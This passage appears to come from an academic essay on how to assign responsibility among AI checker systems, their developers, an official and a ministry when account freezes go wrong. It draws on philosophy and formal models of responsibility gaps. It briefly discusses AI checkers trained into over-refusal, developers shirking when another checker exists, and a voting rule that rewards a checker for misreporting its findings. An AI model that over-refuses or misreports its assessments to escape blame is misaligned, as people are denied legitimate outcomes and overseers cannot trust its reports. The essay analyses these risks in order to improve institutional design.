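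Cooper and colleagues use the political scientist Mark Bovens's account of accountability, in which one party owes explanations to a "forum", such as a court or an oversight committee, that can question and judge that party and possibly impose sanctions. Somebody therefore has to decide in advance who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. The ministry could require each developer to name a person who will answer a tribunal's questions within a week. The inquiry would then have someone to question, though this would not settle who is to blame.

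### A developer whose system works as described

The cases so far involve a fault inside one of the systems, but C might also let a wrongful list through while following its published values faithfully. For example, C's developer might have published a rule that C will not object to a freeze of less than 30 days if the account holder can appeal. The ministry then proposes to freeze 200 accounts for 28 days on evidence that later proves worthless. C applies the rule correctly and approves the freeze, and eleven families lose their homes before a tribunal hears their appeals.

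A developer that sells a system for use on other people needs a defence that it can give to those people as well as to the buyer. Here the developer can say that it warned the ministry, but the families never read the rule or agreed to it.

Whether the developer is to blame depends mainly on whether the rule was reasonable. If tribunals normally decided such appeals within three days, the rule was a sensible judgment that turned out badly, and the developer is answerable but not to blame. If the developer knew that tribunals took six weeks, the rule was reckless. The developer could not plead ignorance either, because anyone who compared C's rule with the tribunals' waiting times could have foreseen the result.

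The developer might reply that it wrote the rule for hundreds of customers, most of them banks that briefly suspend suspicious accounts. Cooper and colleagues discuss this gap between a model's general purpose and its specific uses, and suggest that a creator who leaves the intended use unclear may be partly to blame. A clear warning against using C for state coercion would therefore shift most of the blame to a ministry that ignored it. The developer could hardly make that defence if it had sold C to the ministry without one.

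C's developer has another defence. The ministry wanted systems with different values, so that a strict checker could catch what a lenient one would approve, and the developer never promised that C would be right by itself. This defence is fair, because a developer that had to satisfy everyone's values could not offer a different perspective. The ministry chose the combination, so it would be responsible if all three systems were lenient. But the defence covers only values about which reasonable people disagree. It does not excuse a developer that trains a checker to ignore evictions.

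### The official who sends the list

The official is the easiest person for an angry public to find. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) analyses several well-known accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage of them. She describes how people misattribute responsibility to someone who had only limited control over what the system did. She calls this person's position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, points out that a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver. A moral crumple zone can arise by accident or by intention.

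The ministry could easily create a moral crumple zone by allowing the official to hold back an approved list, giving her four minutes to look at it, and recording her as the "responsible officer". If the list has 200 names, she has 1.2 seconds for each. After a wrongful freeze, the record would show that she had the power to prevent it.

In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) propose criteria for judging whether such a role is appropriate. Among other things, the person's duties should be clear, achievable with the available support, and compatible with their other duties. They say it is unrealistic to expect a human to take over instantly from a self-driving car. For human oversight of AI in particular, Buddeberg also requires that the supervisor understand how the system works, be able to consider the moral and legal aspects of each decision, and have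 enough time for a critical review. The official meets none of these requirements. By Thompson's second criterion, she has a good excuse for most of what went wrong, but the managers who set her workload do not.

The official still deserves blame if she copied the wrong identity number into a case file, or if she noticed that the list contained a journalist who had criticised the minister and said nothing. Elish's idea concerns blame wrongly placed on an operator, so it doesn't excuse one who was really at fault. Inquiries also need to watch for the opposite error, in which everyone blames the software. Either error can protect the managers who arranged the work.

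### The ministry as a group agent

It might also be fitting to blame the ministry itself, in addition to people who work there. Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), argue that an organisation can be an agent in its own right if it forms judgments about the world, has aims, and can act on the two together. Such a group agent is fit to be held responsible for a choice under three conditions:

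1. It faces a morally significant choice, in which it may do something good or bad.
2. It has the understanding and the access to evidence that it needs to judge its options.
3. It has the control needed to choose between them.

The ministry meets these conditions when it decides to adopt the three systems. The choice affects people's livelihoods, and the ministry could have commissioned tests or rejected the systems. It may even have known something that none of its employees did. Perhaps procurement staff knew that B and C were built on the same underlying model, while statistics staff knew that this model often mistakes charities for shell companies. No employee knew both facts, so none could foresee that both checkers would wrongly approve freezes on charities. The ministry had both facts in its files and could have combined them.

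It is less clear that the ministry meets the second condition when it freezes a particular account. It has delegated that judgment to A, B and C, and it may have kept nobody who can examine their reasons. But the ministry chose to give up that capacity, so it can still be to blame for doing so.

Thompson doubts that much depends on whether organisations are moral agents. A court can fine an organisation without settling the question. Even if an organisation is a moral agent, its members suffer the consequences when it is blamed and have to make any changes that follow. He accepts that organisations can be responsible in some way, but objects to holding only the organisation responsible, because this blames or excuses all its members equally. Porter and colleagues treat institutions as moral agents, but only in a weak sense that reduces to the agency of their individual members.

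The case of the two offices casts doubt on that reduction, since the ministry seems more culpable than either office. A defender could answer that some senior manager had a duty to make the offices share what they knew. If such a manager exists, the inquiry should identify them, because a reform has to start with a particular person's duties. If nobody ever had that duty, blaming the ministry is a reasonable way to say that it should have given the duty to someone.

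### Whether the three systems form one agent

List extends the comparison to AI in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Companies and AI systems are both non-human, and both can pursue goals and affect society. He tentatively argues that an AI system, like a company, could be a responsible moral agent under certain conditions. He also suggests that regulators should permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents or some arrangement transfers liability to another party. Porter and colleagues deny that present AI systems are moral agents, because such systems cannot choose to act otherwise than they do.

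List and Pettit's conditions can also be applied to A, B and C taken together. The trio does not seem to be an agent, so the conditions for responsibility do not apply to it. The three systems produce one verdict on each list, as a panel would, but by design they have no shared aim. A looks for suspects, B applies the law and C protects people's rights. The rule that a list needs all three approvals comes from the ministry, and the systems cannot change it. If they approve one list and reject an identical one a week later, nothing in the arrangement corrects the inconsistency. Anyone who asks why a list passed will get three separate answers.

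A group whose members have opposing aims can still be an agent. A state whose president and parliament are rivals can sign a treaty and keep to it, because it has procedures for settling disputes and officials who remember earlier commitments. The ministry could give its systems something similar, such as a shared record of precedents and a discussion in which each system has to answer the others' objections.

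In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) consider what software agents would need to hold each other to account. They draw on a three-phase analysis in which one party gives an account of its conduct, another questions it, and the questioner then judges the conduct and may impose a sanction or demand a change. B could ask C to explain an approval, find that C relied on an outdated register, and require it to consult a second one in future. This might prevent later mistakes even if neither system is an appropriate target of blame.

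Cranefield and Oren note that people who expect to answer for their decisions may become too cautious, but they do not think rational software agents should have this problem. That seems optimistic for AI checkers, because training can also make them too cautious. A checker whose training penalises every wrongful approval but few wrongful refusals will tend to refuse too much.

Making the three systems more like one agent would also probably make their mistakes more similar, because they would adopt the same precedents and persuade each other. The group could explain its decisions better, but the ministry would lose some of the independence it wanted from having three systems. As long as the systems remain separate, the blame that seems to belong to all of them together should go mainly to the institution that combined them.

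### When a checker fails to block

A failure to block is an omission or close to one, and people omit countless things. Sartorio (2004), in *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It*, mentions a standard puzzle in which a plant dies after someone who promised to water it fails to do so. The promise explains why people blame that person and not the Queen of England, though the plant would also have lived if she had watered it. Contracts play a similar role in the ministry. B's developer agreed to supply a system that stops unlawful lists, whereas the company that supplies the printers did not.

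Roughly, a party is to blame for an omission if it had a duty to act, was able to act, and knew or should have known that it needed to. The division of labour mostly affects the duty. C's task is to assess harm, so its developer is not normally to blame if C misses a subtle legal error. But a limited task does not remove the duty to report an obvious problem, just as a surveyor inspecting a roof should still mention smoke in the kitchen. If C notes in its own analysis of a list that the law behind the list expired last year, a developer that trained C to disregard everything outside its task is to blame for that choice.

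The ministry requires three approvals for each list, so a checker that breaks down stops the list. If the ministry instead let a list go ahead unless a checker objected within an hour, B's silence might mean that it found no fault, that the file was too long for it to read, or that its server had failed. The inquiry would need further records to tell which. If a breakdown then led to a wrongful freeze, the people who decided to treat silence as consent would have to justify that decision.

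In the original arrangement, any one refusal would have stopped the wrongful freeze, so every approval was a cause of it. If B's developer says that C should have stopped the list, that is a reason to blame C's developer as well, but not a reason to blame B's developer less. Thompson's argument about replaceable officials applies here too. If the presence of another checker excused B's developer, it would also excuse C's, and the ministry could make everyone blameless by buying a second checker.

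Relying on others is sometimes a good excuse. A surgeon may rely on the anaesthetist, whose training and task are different. C's developer may likewise rely on A for the facts if the developer has good evidence that A gets them right. Relying on a check is much harder to excuse when nobody has confirmed that the check is taking place.

Carroll (2004), in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, describes two pilots who had to identify a pair of helicopters independently. The second pilot could not get a clear view and said only that he saw two helicopters. Each pilot assumed that the other had identified them correctly. The procedure required two checks, but a correct identification by either pilot would have revealed the mistake. Before relying on B, C's developer should therefore ask what B examines, because "approved" may mean only that B found nothing wrong in the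 half of the file it could read.

### Why more checkers may protect people less

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned that more guards might produce less security. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) identifies three ways this could happen, and all three could affect the ministry.

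In a common failure, a single cause defeats several safeguards. Three systems that consult the same corrupted company register may all approve the same wrongful list. Models from different developers can also share errors for less obvious reasons, which researchers have begun to measure. An extra safeguard can also introduce new dangers. An extra guard might be a traitor, and each extra developer with access to the case files is another company from which criminals could steal them.

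Another is shirking, where people do less because others are also on duty. Experiments would have to show whether AI systems do this, but their developers certainly could. In the earlier arithmetic, each checker missed 10% of wrongful lists and the two together missed 1%. If both developers save money and let their miss rates rise to about 32%, the two checkers together miss 10%, the same as one careful checker alone.

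B's developer is strongly tempted to save money when C is also checking. If B works alone, cutting its miss rate from 10% to 5% stops another 50 wrongful lists in every 1,000. If a careful C is also checking, the same improvement stops only five. It may therefore be reasonable for the developer to spend its money elsewhere, as long as it knows how well C performs and tells the ministry what it is doing. But it is to blame if it simply assumes that the other company will be careful.

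Sagan's remaining concern is that people who feel safer may become overconfident and take greater risks. If the ministry's staff respond to the second checker by proposing ten times as many wrongful lists, the same number will get through as before.

There is limited evidence on how often these possibilities occur. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system as the number of guards increased. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Common failures could make extra guards counterproductive, and shirking made that effect worse, but overconfidence did not make the system backfire. Real guards may behave differently from simulated ones. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, adds further reasons for concern, but points out that such arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, not that more guards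 would fail to bring a substantial benefit. The same is true of checkers. In the example above, both developers had to let their miss rates more than triple before the second checker became useless.

Sagan's analysis still weakens a ministry's plea of ignorance. By Thompson's standard, it is enough that the ministry should have known that failures of this kind were probable, and the warning has been in print since 2004. The ministry can test B and C together on old lists, and it can also count how many more lists its staff propose after they get a new checker. The developers have a better excuse than the ministry until it shows them the results of the joint tests.

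### When both checkers wrongly refuse

Wrongful blocking is different. If B and C both refuse to freeze the fraud ring's accounts, each developer can truthfully say that the other system's refusal would have blocked the freeze anyway.

Sartorio discusses a case in which a chemical leak is about to cause an explosion, and the only way to prevent it is for two workers in different rooms to press their buttons at the same time. They cannot contact each other, and each independently decides to keep reading a magazine. Sartorio argues that both are responsible for the explosion, because otherwise each worker's bad conduct would excuse the other's, even though the explosion happened because both behaved badly.

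In a second version, a machine controls the other button and it jams. The remaining worker still reads his magazine. Sartorio holds that he is responsible for failing to try, but not for the explosion, because the jam meant he could not have prevented it.

She also makes the surprising claim that neither worker's individual failure caused the explosion, even in the first version. She reasons that the first worker's failure to press the button has the same effects whether a person or a machine controls the second button. So if that failure was not a cause when the machine jammed, it was not a cause when the other worker did nothing. The cause was that the two buttons were not pressed together, and in the first version both workers are responsible for that joint failure. On her view, people are responsible for an outcome only by being responsible for something that caused it, and that cause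 can be the conduct of a group.

In the fraud ring, then, both developers are responsible for the victims' losses if both knowingly shipped faulty checkers. But if C refused only because a registry gave it false data, C is like the jammed button. B's developer is then to blame for its faulty system but not for the losses, as in the lake case.

Thompson's modified causal test gives a less lenient result. B's refusal would have been necessary for the losses if C had not also refused, so it counts as a cause whatever C's reason for refusing. Porter and colleagues suggest a test with the same implication. Their test counts something as a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that is sufficient for the outcome. Sartorio would object that such tests count far too many things as causes. Under them, a doctor who did not operate on an inoperable tumour would be a cause of the patient's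 death.

Thompson modified his test so that culpable people could not all escape responsibility by pointing to each other. That danger does not arise when C's refusal was innocent, and Sartorio's verdict then seems fairer. The verdict is awkward for AI systems, however, because C is itself a mechanism, so whether B's developer is responsible for the losses depends on whether some person was at fault for C's refusal. Both companies would benefit if the inquiry concluded that the refusal was an unavoidable malfunction, and C's developer may be the only one with records that could disprove this.

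The ministry is harder to excuse. It might argue that freezing an innocent person's account harms them, while refusing a freeze only fails to help the ring's victims, and that the duty not to harm is stronger. This is a good reason to accept more wrongful refusals than wrongful freezes, but the ministry took on the task of protecting people from fraud and gave the official no way to override a mistaken refusal. It could restore that power, but the official could then also override the checkers for bad reasons. Giving the power to a judge outside the ministry would be safer, though the delay would give the ring some time to move its money.

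### Responsibility for the design

Many of these failures come from how somebody arranged the systems and the people around them. Thompson proposes that inquiries should examine who is responsible for an organisation's design, not only who is responsible for outcomes. People who know about a dangerous defect and have the power to correct it may be responsible for the resulting harm, even if the harm is very large. But searching for past designers can raise the problem of many hands again, because some have left, some knew about the defect but could not fix it, and others could have fixed it but did not know about it.

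Thompson therefore also proposes that governments appoint particular people to monitor an organisation's structure and to change it or recommend changes. If they neglect that duty, it will be clear whom to blame for the next disaster, even if many people contributed to it. He admits the irony of solving the problem of many hands by adding more hands, but these people would have precisely defined duties. They would need to be both independent and knowledgeable, which is difficult because the people who know an organisation best often have friends in it.

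Two of his examples are close to the ministry's situation. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers, the American agency that regulated offshore drilling was also responsible for promoting it. The government later split the agency. For the same reason, an office that runs the ministry's freeze programme should not also monitor the checkers.

The other example is the credit rating agencies, which gave their highest ratings to some very risky securities before the financial crisis that began in 2007. The banks that sold the securities chose and paid the agencies, and could go elsewhere if they disliked a rating. The ministry could put the same pressure on its checkers by replacing a strict C with a more lenient system. In 2010 the US Senate adopted a proposal for an independent board that would assign an agency to each new security, and the bank would pay the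 agency regardless of the rating. Congress dropped the proposal from the final law. A similar board could assign checkers to the ministry and test them jointly. It would set standards without reviewing each list, so it would not become another checker that needs checking.

Thompson also wants inquiries to establish which individuals made which decisions, even if nobody is punished. He criticises the commission on the September 11 attacks for avoiding this and blaming general causes such as a "failure of imagination". One of its chairs explained that a list of culprits would have split the commission. Thompson replies that reformers cannot redesign a job without knowing what the person in it did and could have done instead. If an inquiry into the wrongful freeze found only "poor coordination between systems", the ministry would have nothing specific to change.

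The commission did recommend a national intelligence director with personal responsibility for coordinating the agencies. Congress created the post but never gave the director the authority over budgets and staff that the job required. A board responsible for the checkers could have the same problem. If its members cannot see B's and C's test results or remove either system, they will be as easy to blame as the official and have about as little power to prevent the next wrongful freeze.

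## Formal models of responsibility when several parties can block a decision

The rules of a procedure largely determine who can prevent an outcome, and computer scientists have proved general results about which rules ensure that somebody is responsible for every outcome. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, represent a procedure as a tree. At each branching point, one or more parties choose an action, and their combined choices determine which branch the decision follows. Every path ends in Yes or No. In the basic version, everyone knows all earlier choices.

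A strategy for an outcome is a plan that guarantees it whatever the other parties do. We can find out who has one by working backwards from the ends of the tree. At an end marked No, every party trivially has a strategy for No. At an earlier point, a party has a strategy for No if at least one of its actions leads only to points where it still has one. A party is counterfactually responsible for an outcome if it had a strategy for the opposite outcome at some point on the path the decision actually took.

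For example, to launch American Minuteman II nuclear missiles, the president must authorise the launch and two officers must then turn their keys at the same moment. The keys are 12 feet apart, so one officer cannot turn both. If the missiles fly, all three people are counterfactually responsible, because each could have prevented the launch alone. If an enemy attacks and the president does not authorise retaliation, nobody is responsible for the failure to respond, because none of the three could have guaranteed a launch without the other two. The same is true if the president gives the order and one officer refuses.

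An outcome that no single party could have prevented is a responsibility void, which Naumov and Tao call a responsibility gap. Unlike the gap that worried Matthias, it can arise when every party is a competent adult.

Suppose the ministry's three systems decide in order, each knowing what the earlier ones decided, and count A's proposal as its approval. If the freeze passes, all three are responsible, since each could have stopped it. If A proposes nothing, nobody is responsible, because A could not have made B and C agree. Nobody is responsible if B refuses either, because C might have refused anyway. But if A and B approve and C refuses, C alone is responsible, since the freeze would have passed with its approval.

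So B or C could refuse the same rightful list for the same bad reason, but only C's refusal would make anyone responsible. If the three systems decided simultaneously, C would not be responsible either, because it could not have guaranteed that the others would approve.

### Why avoiding voids requires a sole decider

Naumov and Tao call a party a dictator at a point in the tree if, from there, it has one strategy that guarantees Yes and another that guarantees No. A procedure is an elected dictatorship if every path through it passes such a point. Different paths can have different dictators, and the "election" may just be the choices that led to that point. Their main theorem is that a procedure with two possible outcomes and perfect information has no responsibility voids if and only if it is an elected dictatorship. The theorem allows simultaneous moves.

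If a party could have brought about either outcome, it is responsible for the one that occurred, because it could have brought about the other.

For the other half, suppose a procedure without voids has a path with no dictator on it. Somebody is responsible for the path's outcome, so at some point somebody could guarantee one outcome or the other. Suppose that at the earliest such point, party X could guarantee a refusal. X could not also guarantee approval, or it would be a dictator, and nobody else could guarantee approval, since X could stop them. The decision can therefore run from there to a refusal without anybody ever gaining the power to guarantee approval. Nobody had that power earlier either, because this was the first point at which anybody could guarantee an outcome. Nobody is responsible for that refusal, so the procedure has a void after all. In the ministry, A is party X. It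 can guarantee a refusal at the start, and when it uses that power it leaves a void.

A responsibility gap can remain even when one party sometimes has the final say. Naumov and Tao imagine a US Senate with two senators and a vice president who breaks ties. The vice president is responsible for the result of every tie, but nobody is responsible when the senators agree.

Another of their examples is closer to the ministry's case. A dean who wants to avoid an unpopular decision can refer it to a committee of three, which decides by majority vote on paper ballots. No committee member is individually responsible, because no single vote guarantees an outcome. But the dean is responsible for every outcome, because the dean could have decided Yes or No personally. If the ministry could have decided each list itself and chose to hand the decision to three systems, it is likewise responsible for every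 outcome, and no outcome is a void. Whether there is a void in the model can thus depend on how far back the tree begins. If parliament had forced the arrangement on the ministry, the ministry would not have this responsibility.

The theorem fails if there are more than two outcomes. Suppose the options are a full freeze, a partial freeze that leaves money for rent, and no freeze. C strikes out one option, and B chooses between the other two. Neither system can impose whichever option it likes, so neither is a dictator. But C could have struck out the option B chose, so somebody is always responsible. A procedure that offers a compromise can therefore avoid both a dictator and a responsibility gap, which a simple veto cannot.

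The other limit is the assumption of perfect information. Naumov and Tao discuss drawing straws, which an English council used in 2017 to settle a tied election. Alice holds a long straw and a short one, and Bob picks one and loses. He could have picked the other, but it would be odd to hold him responsible when he did not know which was which. Naumov and Tao therefore count a party as responsible only if it knew a strategy that would have prevented the outcome. Under this definition, an elected dictatorship still has no responsibility voids if its deciders know how to bring about either outcome. But some other procedures also have no voids, because a decider may know how to bring about one outcome and have a way to bring about the other without knowing what it is.

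Like Bob, a checker that cannot detect a forged case file can approve or refuse, but cannot tell which would be right. It may be responsible if the outcomes in the tree are "frozen" and "not frozen", but not if they are "right decision" and "wrong decision" and a forger moves first. Families who are wrongly listed will care more about whether the decision was right.

### Avoiding overlap as well

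A procedure can also leave too many parties responsible. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, study outcomes that two or more parties could each have prevented. They call this "diffusion of responsibility", but psychologists use that term for people's failure to act in groups, so "overlapping responsibility" is clearer. In their model, the parties act one at a time, knowing all earlier choices, and there may be any number of options.

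The main example is the American president's veto. Congress passes a bill, the president vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto. The president could have signed the bill, and Congress could have overridden the veto, so both are responsible for the bill's failure. The model treats Congress as a single party that can always override, but an override needs two thirds of each chamber, so the problem of many hands arises again among the members of Congress.

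Any sequential procedure that never produces overlapping responsibility must be an elected dictatorship. Roughly, this is because if a party acting before the final choice could have prevented the eventual outcome, it shares responsibility with whoever made that choice. Earlier parties may therefore influence who decides last, but they must leave that party every option. The full proof is much longer and begins by reducing each tree to the smallest one that preserves every party's powers.

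With only two parties, one must be a plain dictator, able to impose any outcome from the start. By the result just described, every path reaches a point where one of the two becomes the sole decider, so they are in effect playing a game that the first to reach that position wins. In a finite game of this sort, one player always has a winning strategy and can therefore impose any outcome from the start.

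With three systems, the ministry has more options. It could let A send each list to either B or C. If C receives the list, it decides alone. If B receives it, B must choose whether A or C makes the final decision. Neither A nor C can guarantee that it will decide, and B never decides, so no system is a dictator at the outset. Exactly one system is responsible for each outcome. But that system also decides alone, so the ministry loses the independent checks it paid for.

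The converse of the theorem does not hold. In the American example, Congress can reject a bill outright or pass it and override any veto, which makes it a dictator from the start, but responsibility still overlaps.

A simultaneous majority vote avoids both overlapping responsibility and a dictator, because nobody is individually responsible for any outcome. People who object to overlapping responsibility do not want this result.

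### The conflict with separation of powers

Separation of powers is meant to prevent anyone from deciding alone. By the theorem on voids, if a yes-or-no procedure prevents this on even one path, it must sometimes produce an outcome for which nobody is counterfactually responsible.

According to Naumov and Tao, a law in ten of the thirteen American colonies needed the assent of the assembly, the governor and the king, so each could block it, just like A, B and C. The first complaint against the king in the Declaration of Independence was that he had refused his assent to necessary laws. Since the king acted last, he was counterfactually responsible for those refusals under the model, which matches the colonists' complaint. But if a governor had blocked the same laws, nobody would have been responsible under the model, a conclusion the colonists would surely have rejected.

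The voids in the ministry's procedure all concern refusals, since every freeze that passes has three responsible parties. This seems a good arrangement for someone who mainly fears the abuse of power. If a would-be dictator tries to freeze the opposition's accounts and B refuses, nobody needs to answer for a refusal that was right. The arrangement is worse for the fraud ring's victims, because nobody answers for a refusal that harms them.

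To protect people harmed by wrongful refusals without giving anyone sole power, the ministry could send every refused list to a judge, who can approve it. The judge then has the final say on refused lists and is responsible for the result. But if all three systems approve a list, nobody is counterfactually responsible for the freeze. B could have refused, but the judge might then have approved the list, so B could not have guaranteed that the accounts stayed open. The same is true of A and C, and the judge never saw the list. The change therefore moves the responsibility void from wrongful refusals to wrongful freezes. Having the judge review approved lists too would remove the void, but it would also make the judge the sole decider.

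The ministry can't avoid the problem by requiring somebody to be responsible only for bad outcomes, because it must choose its procedure before it knows which lists are wrongful. If a list is wrongful, the bad outcome is a freeze, and the original procedure always has somebody responsible for that. But if the list is rightful, the bad outcome is a refusal, so the ministry has to consider both outcomes.

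It is less clear that overlap is a problem at all. Naumov and Tao consider it undesirable because it can create a "circle of blame" in which everyone points at someone else, and because people in groups may leave it to others to act. Those are claims about behaviour, which no theorem can confirm. In the case of the mayor's two assassins, overlap reduces neither killer's responsibility. An institution would have good reason to prefer having three parties who could each have stopped a wrongful freeze to having none who could.

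### Blocking as bringing something about

The judge example also suggests that the definition is flawed. B approved a list it should have refused, and refusing would at least have put the case before a judge. That seems enough to hold the people behind B responsible for something.

The definition comes from the principle that a person is responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the principle its best-known statement in 1969, in order to attack it. He imagined someone who decides to do wrong, unaware that another man stands ready to make him do it if he wavers. The other man never needs to interfere, so the wrongdoer seems responsible even though he could not have done otherwise. A checker that refuses a rightful list is in a similar position if another checker is ready to refuse it too.

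The formal papers also strengthen the principle in two ways. They treat its necessary condition for responsibility ("only if") as a definition, and they interpret "could have done otherwise" as having a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. Suppose three systems vote simultaneously and a freeze passes by two votes to one. Either system in the majority would have stopped the freeze by voting against it. Neither is counterfactually responsible under this definition, because its vote against the freeze would not have stopped it if the other two had both voted in favor.

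Another reading of responsibility depends on what a party did rather than what it could have done. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, discuss prisoners on death row who petition for clemency. In many American states, a clemency board and the governor must both support the petition. Suppose neither does, and DNA evidence later shows that the prisoner was innocent. Neither was counterfactually responsible for the execution, because neither could have guaranteed clemency, and changing the order in which they decide doesn't close this responsibility gap. But each made the execution certain by withholding support, which logicians call "seeing to it" that the outcome occurs.

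On this reading, B is responsible when it blocks the freeze on the fraud ring, whatever C would have done, which is much closer to what the victims would think. But the reading has the opposite weakness when a freeze passes. If the three systems decide simultaneously, no single approval makes the freeze certain, so none of them sees to it that the freeze happens. If they decide in order, only C does, because its approval comes last. An inquiry could hold responsible any party who satisfies either reading. Someone would then be responsible for every outcome under a rule that requires unanimous approval, but still for no outcome under a simultaneous majority vote, where no single vote can guarantee or prevent a freeze.

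### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* measures responsibility by degree instead of treating it as a yes-or-no question. A party's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of changes elsewhere that would make the party's choice decisive. If the party's choice did not help cause the outcome, its degree is 0.

In an election won by 6 votes to 5, each winning vote is already decisive, so k is 0 and each of the six winning voters has a degree of responsibility of 1. In an 11–0 election, five other votes would have to change before any one voter could reverse the result, so k is 5. Chockler (2016) explains in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that each voter's degree is then 1/6. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives a degree of 1/501 for a vote of 1,001 to 0.

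If three systems approve a freeze by 3 votes to 0 under majority rule, one other system would have to change its vote before any given system's vote became decisive. So k is 1, and each system's degree of responsibility is 1/2. The three degrees add up to 3/2, so they are not shares of a fixed amount. The table compares the three readings when all the systems decide simultaneously.

| Rule and result | Could have guaranteed the opposite | Made the result certain | Degree of responsibility |
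|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, all approve | A, B and C | Nobody | 1 each |
| Unanimity, only C refuses | Nobody | C | C: 1 |
| Unanimity, B and C refuse | Nobody | B and C | B and C: 1/2 each |
| Majority, 3–0 for a freeze | Nobody | Nobody | 1/2 each |
| Majority, 2–1 for a freeze | Nobody | Nobody | 1 for each system in the majority |

If responsibility comes in degrees, somebody is responsible in every row, but the fractions are hard to interpret. If B and C both refuse for equally bad reasons, each has half the degree of responsibility that C would have had if only C had refused, though C did the same thing in both cases. The assassins each get 1/2 as well, although on the view described earlier each is fully responsible for the mayor's death. The number measures how close a party's choice came to being decisive, so it is better evidence about causation than about blame.

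Chockler and Halpern measure blame separately, to account for what a party knew. A party's degree of blame is its expected degree of responsibility, given its beliefs. Chockler illustrates this with ten marksmen who shoot a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows who. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

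This lets us calculate how much a second checker reduces the first checker's blame. Suppose that, under the unanimity rule, B approves A's wrongful list, and B's developer believes that C approves only one wrongful list in ten. B's degree of responsibility is 1 if C also approves and 0 if C refuses, because then no freeze happens. B's blame is the expected degree of responsibility, which is 0.1, compared with 1 if there were no C.

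That seems far too generous if the developer never asked how often the two systems fail together. In the earlier joint-test example, C also approved 60 of the 100 wrongful lists that B approved, so the blame rises to 0.6. An inquiry that uses this measure should therefore calculate it from what the developer ought to have known. The inquiry would also have to decide whether the developer was to blame for B's approval, which is a mistake even when C catches it.

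### Votes on separate questions

Philosophers reached similar results by studying procedures like the one in the earlier example, where the systems voted separately on the evidence, the law and the harm. Each system rejected a different point, yet the ministry still froze the accounts. Social choice theorists call this the discursive dilemma.

Under the strict definition, the freeze leaves a responsibility void, because nobody could have guaranteed a different result. But on Chockler and Halpern's measure, each system has a degree of responsibility of 1. A rejected the freeze because of the harm, but it voted that the evidence was sound. That point passed by a single vote, so there would have been no freeze if A had voted the other way on it. The same is true of B. C's vote that the freeze was lawful was also decisive, because that point passed by a single vote too.

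Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, note that in such procedures hardly anyone has a strategy that guarantees an outcome. This is why Braham and van Hees, and later Duijf and Van De Putte in *The Problem of No Hands* (2022), use a weaker standard, by which a party could have done otherwise if it did not take the action most effective in preventing the outcome.

By this standard, system A would be responsible for the freeze, because the most effective way to prevent it was to vote No on all three points, including the two it judged to be true. A checker could escape responsibility only by misreporting what it found in the evidence and the law. That is a bad incentive for a system whose developer wants honest reports, and it suggests that the ministry, which chose to count votes point by point, is the better candidate for blame.

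The example also shows the fragmentation that Braham and van Hees describe, since A and B decided the point about evidence, A and C the point about the law, and B and C the point about harm. Braham and van Hees proved that a procedure of this kind that avoids both voids and fragmentation must be a dictatorship. Duijf and Van De Putte worked out exactly when such procedures have voids, and their conditions do not involve dictators. So whether avoiding voids requires a sole decider depends partly on how responsibility is defined and partly on what other conditions the procedure must meet.

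### Responsibility for the fact that nobody is responsible

Another way to deal with a void is to ask who could have prevented it. Jiang and Naumov describe a conference paper that nobody reviewed. A reviewer who was assigned the paper is responsible for the missing review, but if nobody was assigned, the programme chair is responsible for failing to assign someone. They call this second-order responsibility.

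Their main example concerns three factories, each with enough of a pollutant to kill the fish in a river, which decide in turn whether to dump it. It has the same structure as the ministry's procedure, with dumping in place of refusing. If C refuses, C is responsible in the ordinary sense. If B refuses, nobody is, but B could have prevented this void by approving, because C would then have been responsible for any later refusal. This makes B second-order responsible. If A refuses to propose the list, nobody is second-order responsible, because B could still have created a void if A had proposed it. But A could have ensured that somebody would be responsible at the first or second order, so A is third-order responsible.

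Jiang and Naumov prove that if n parties each act once in a fixed sequence, and they had some way to avoid the bad outcome, then at least one of them is responsible for it at order n or lower. In the ministry, that party is always the one that refused.

This result is satisfying, but it is less clear why the fraud ring's victims should care about A's third-order responsibility. They lost their savings and want somebody to answer for that loss. On this account, A is at fault for failing to ensure that somebody would be responsible, or at least responsible for the fact that nobody was. That is a strange reason for reaching the right party, and the simpler explanation is that A blocked the list.

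The main alternative is to hold responsible the smallest group whose members could together have prevented the outcome. If A approves and B refuses, that group is B and C, because both were needed to guarantee approval. This fills the responsibility void by including a party that did nothing wrong, since C may never have seen the list or may have been ready to approve it.

Even finding out whether a procedure has voids can be difficult. Jiang and Naumov consider procedures in which each party acts once in a fixed order and a logical formula states which combinations of choices are acceptable. Deciding whether such a procedure is free of overlap is Π2-complete, which puts it among the hardest questions of the form "for every choice here, is there a choice there that makes the formula true?" Deciding whether it is free of voids is Π3-complete, which adds another "for every", but deciding whether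 it is free of both is only Π2-complete. If responsibility up to order d is allowed, deciding whether the procedure is free of voids becomes Π(2d+1)-complete, so each additional order makes the question harder.

These statements describe the worst case as procedures grow. Three yes-or-no systems have only eight combinations of choices, which a person could check by hand, but 30 systems have over a billion. An institution that combines many systems should therefore avoid complicated rules if it wants to know in advance whether somebody will be responsible.

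### The claim that accountability becomes impossible

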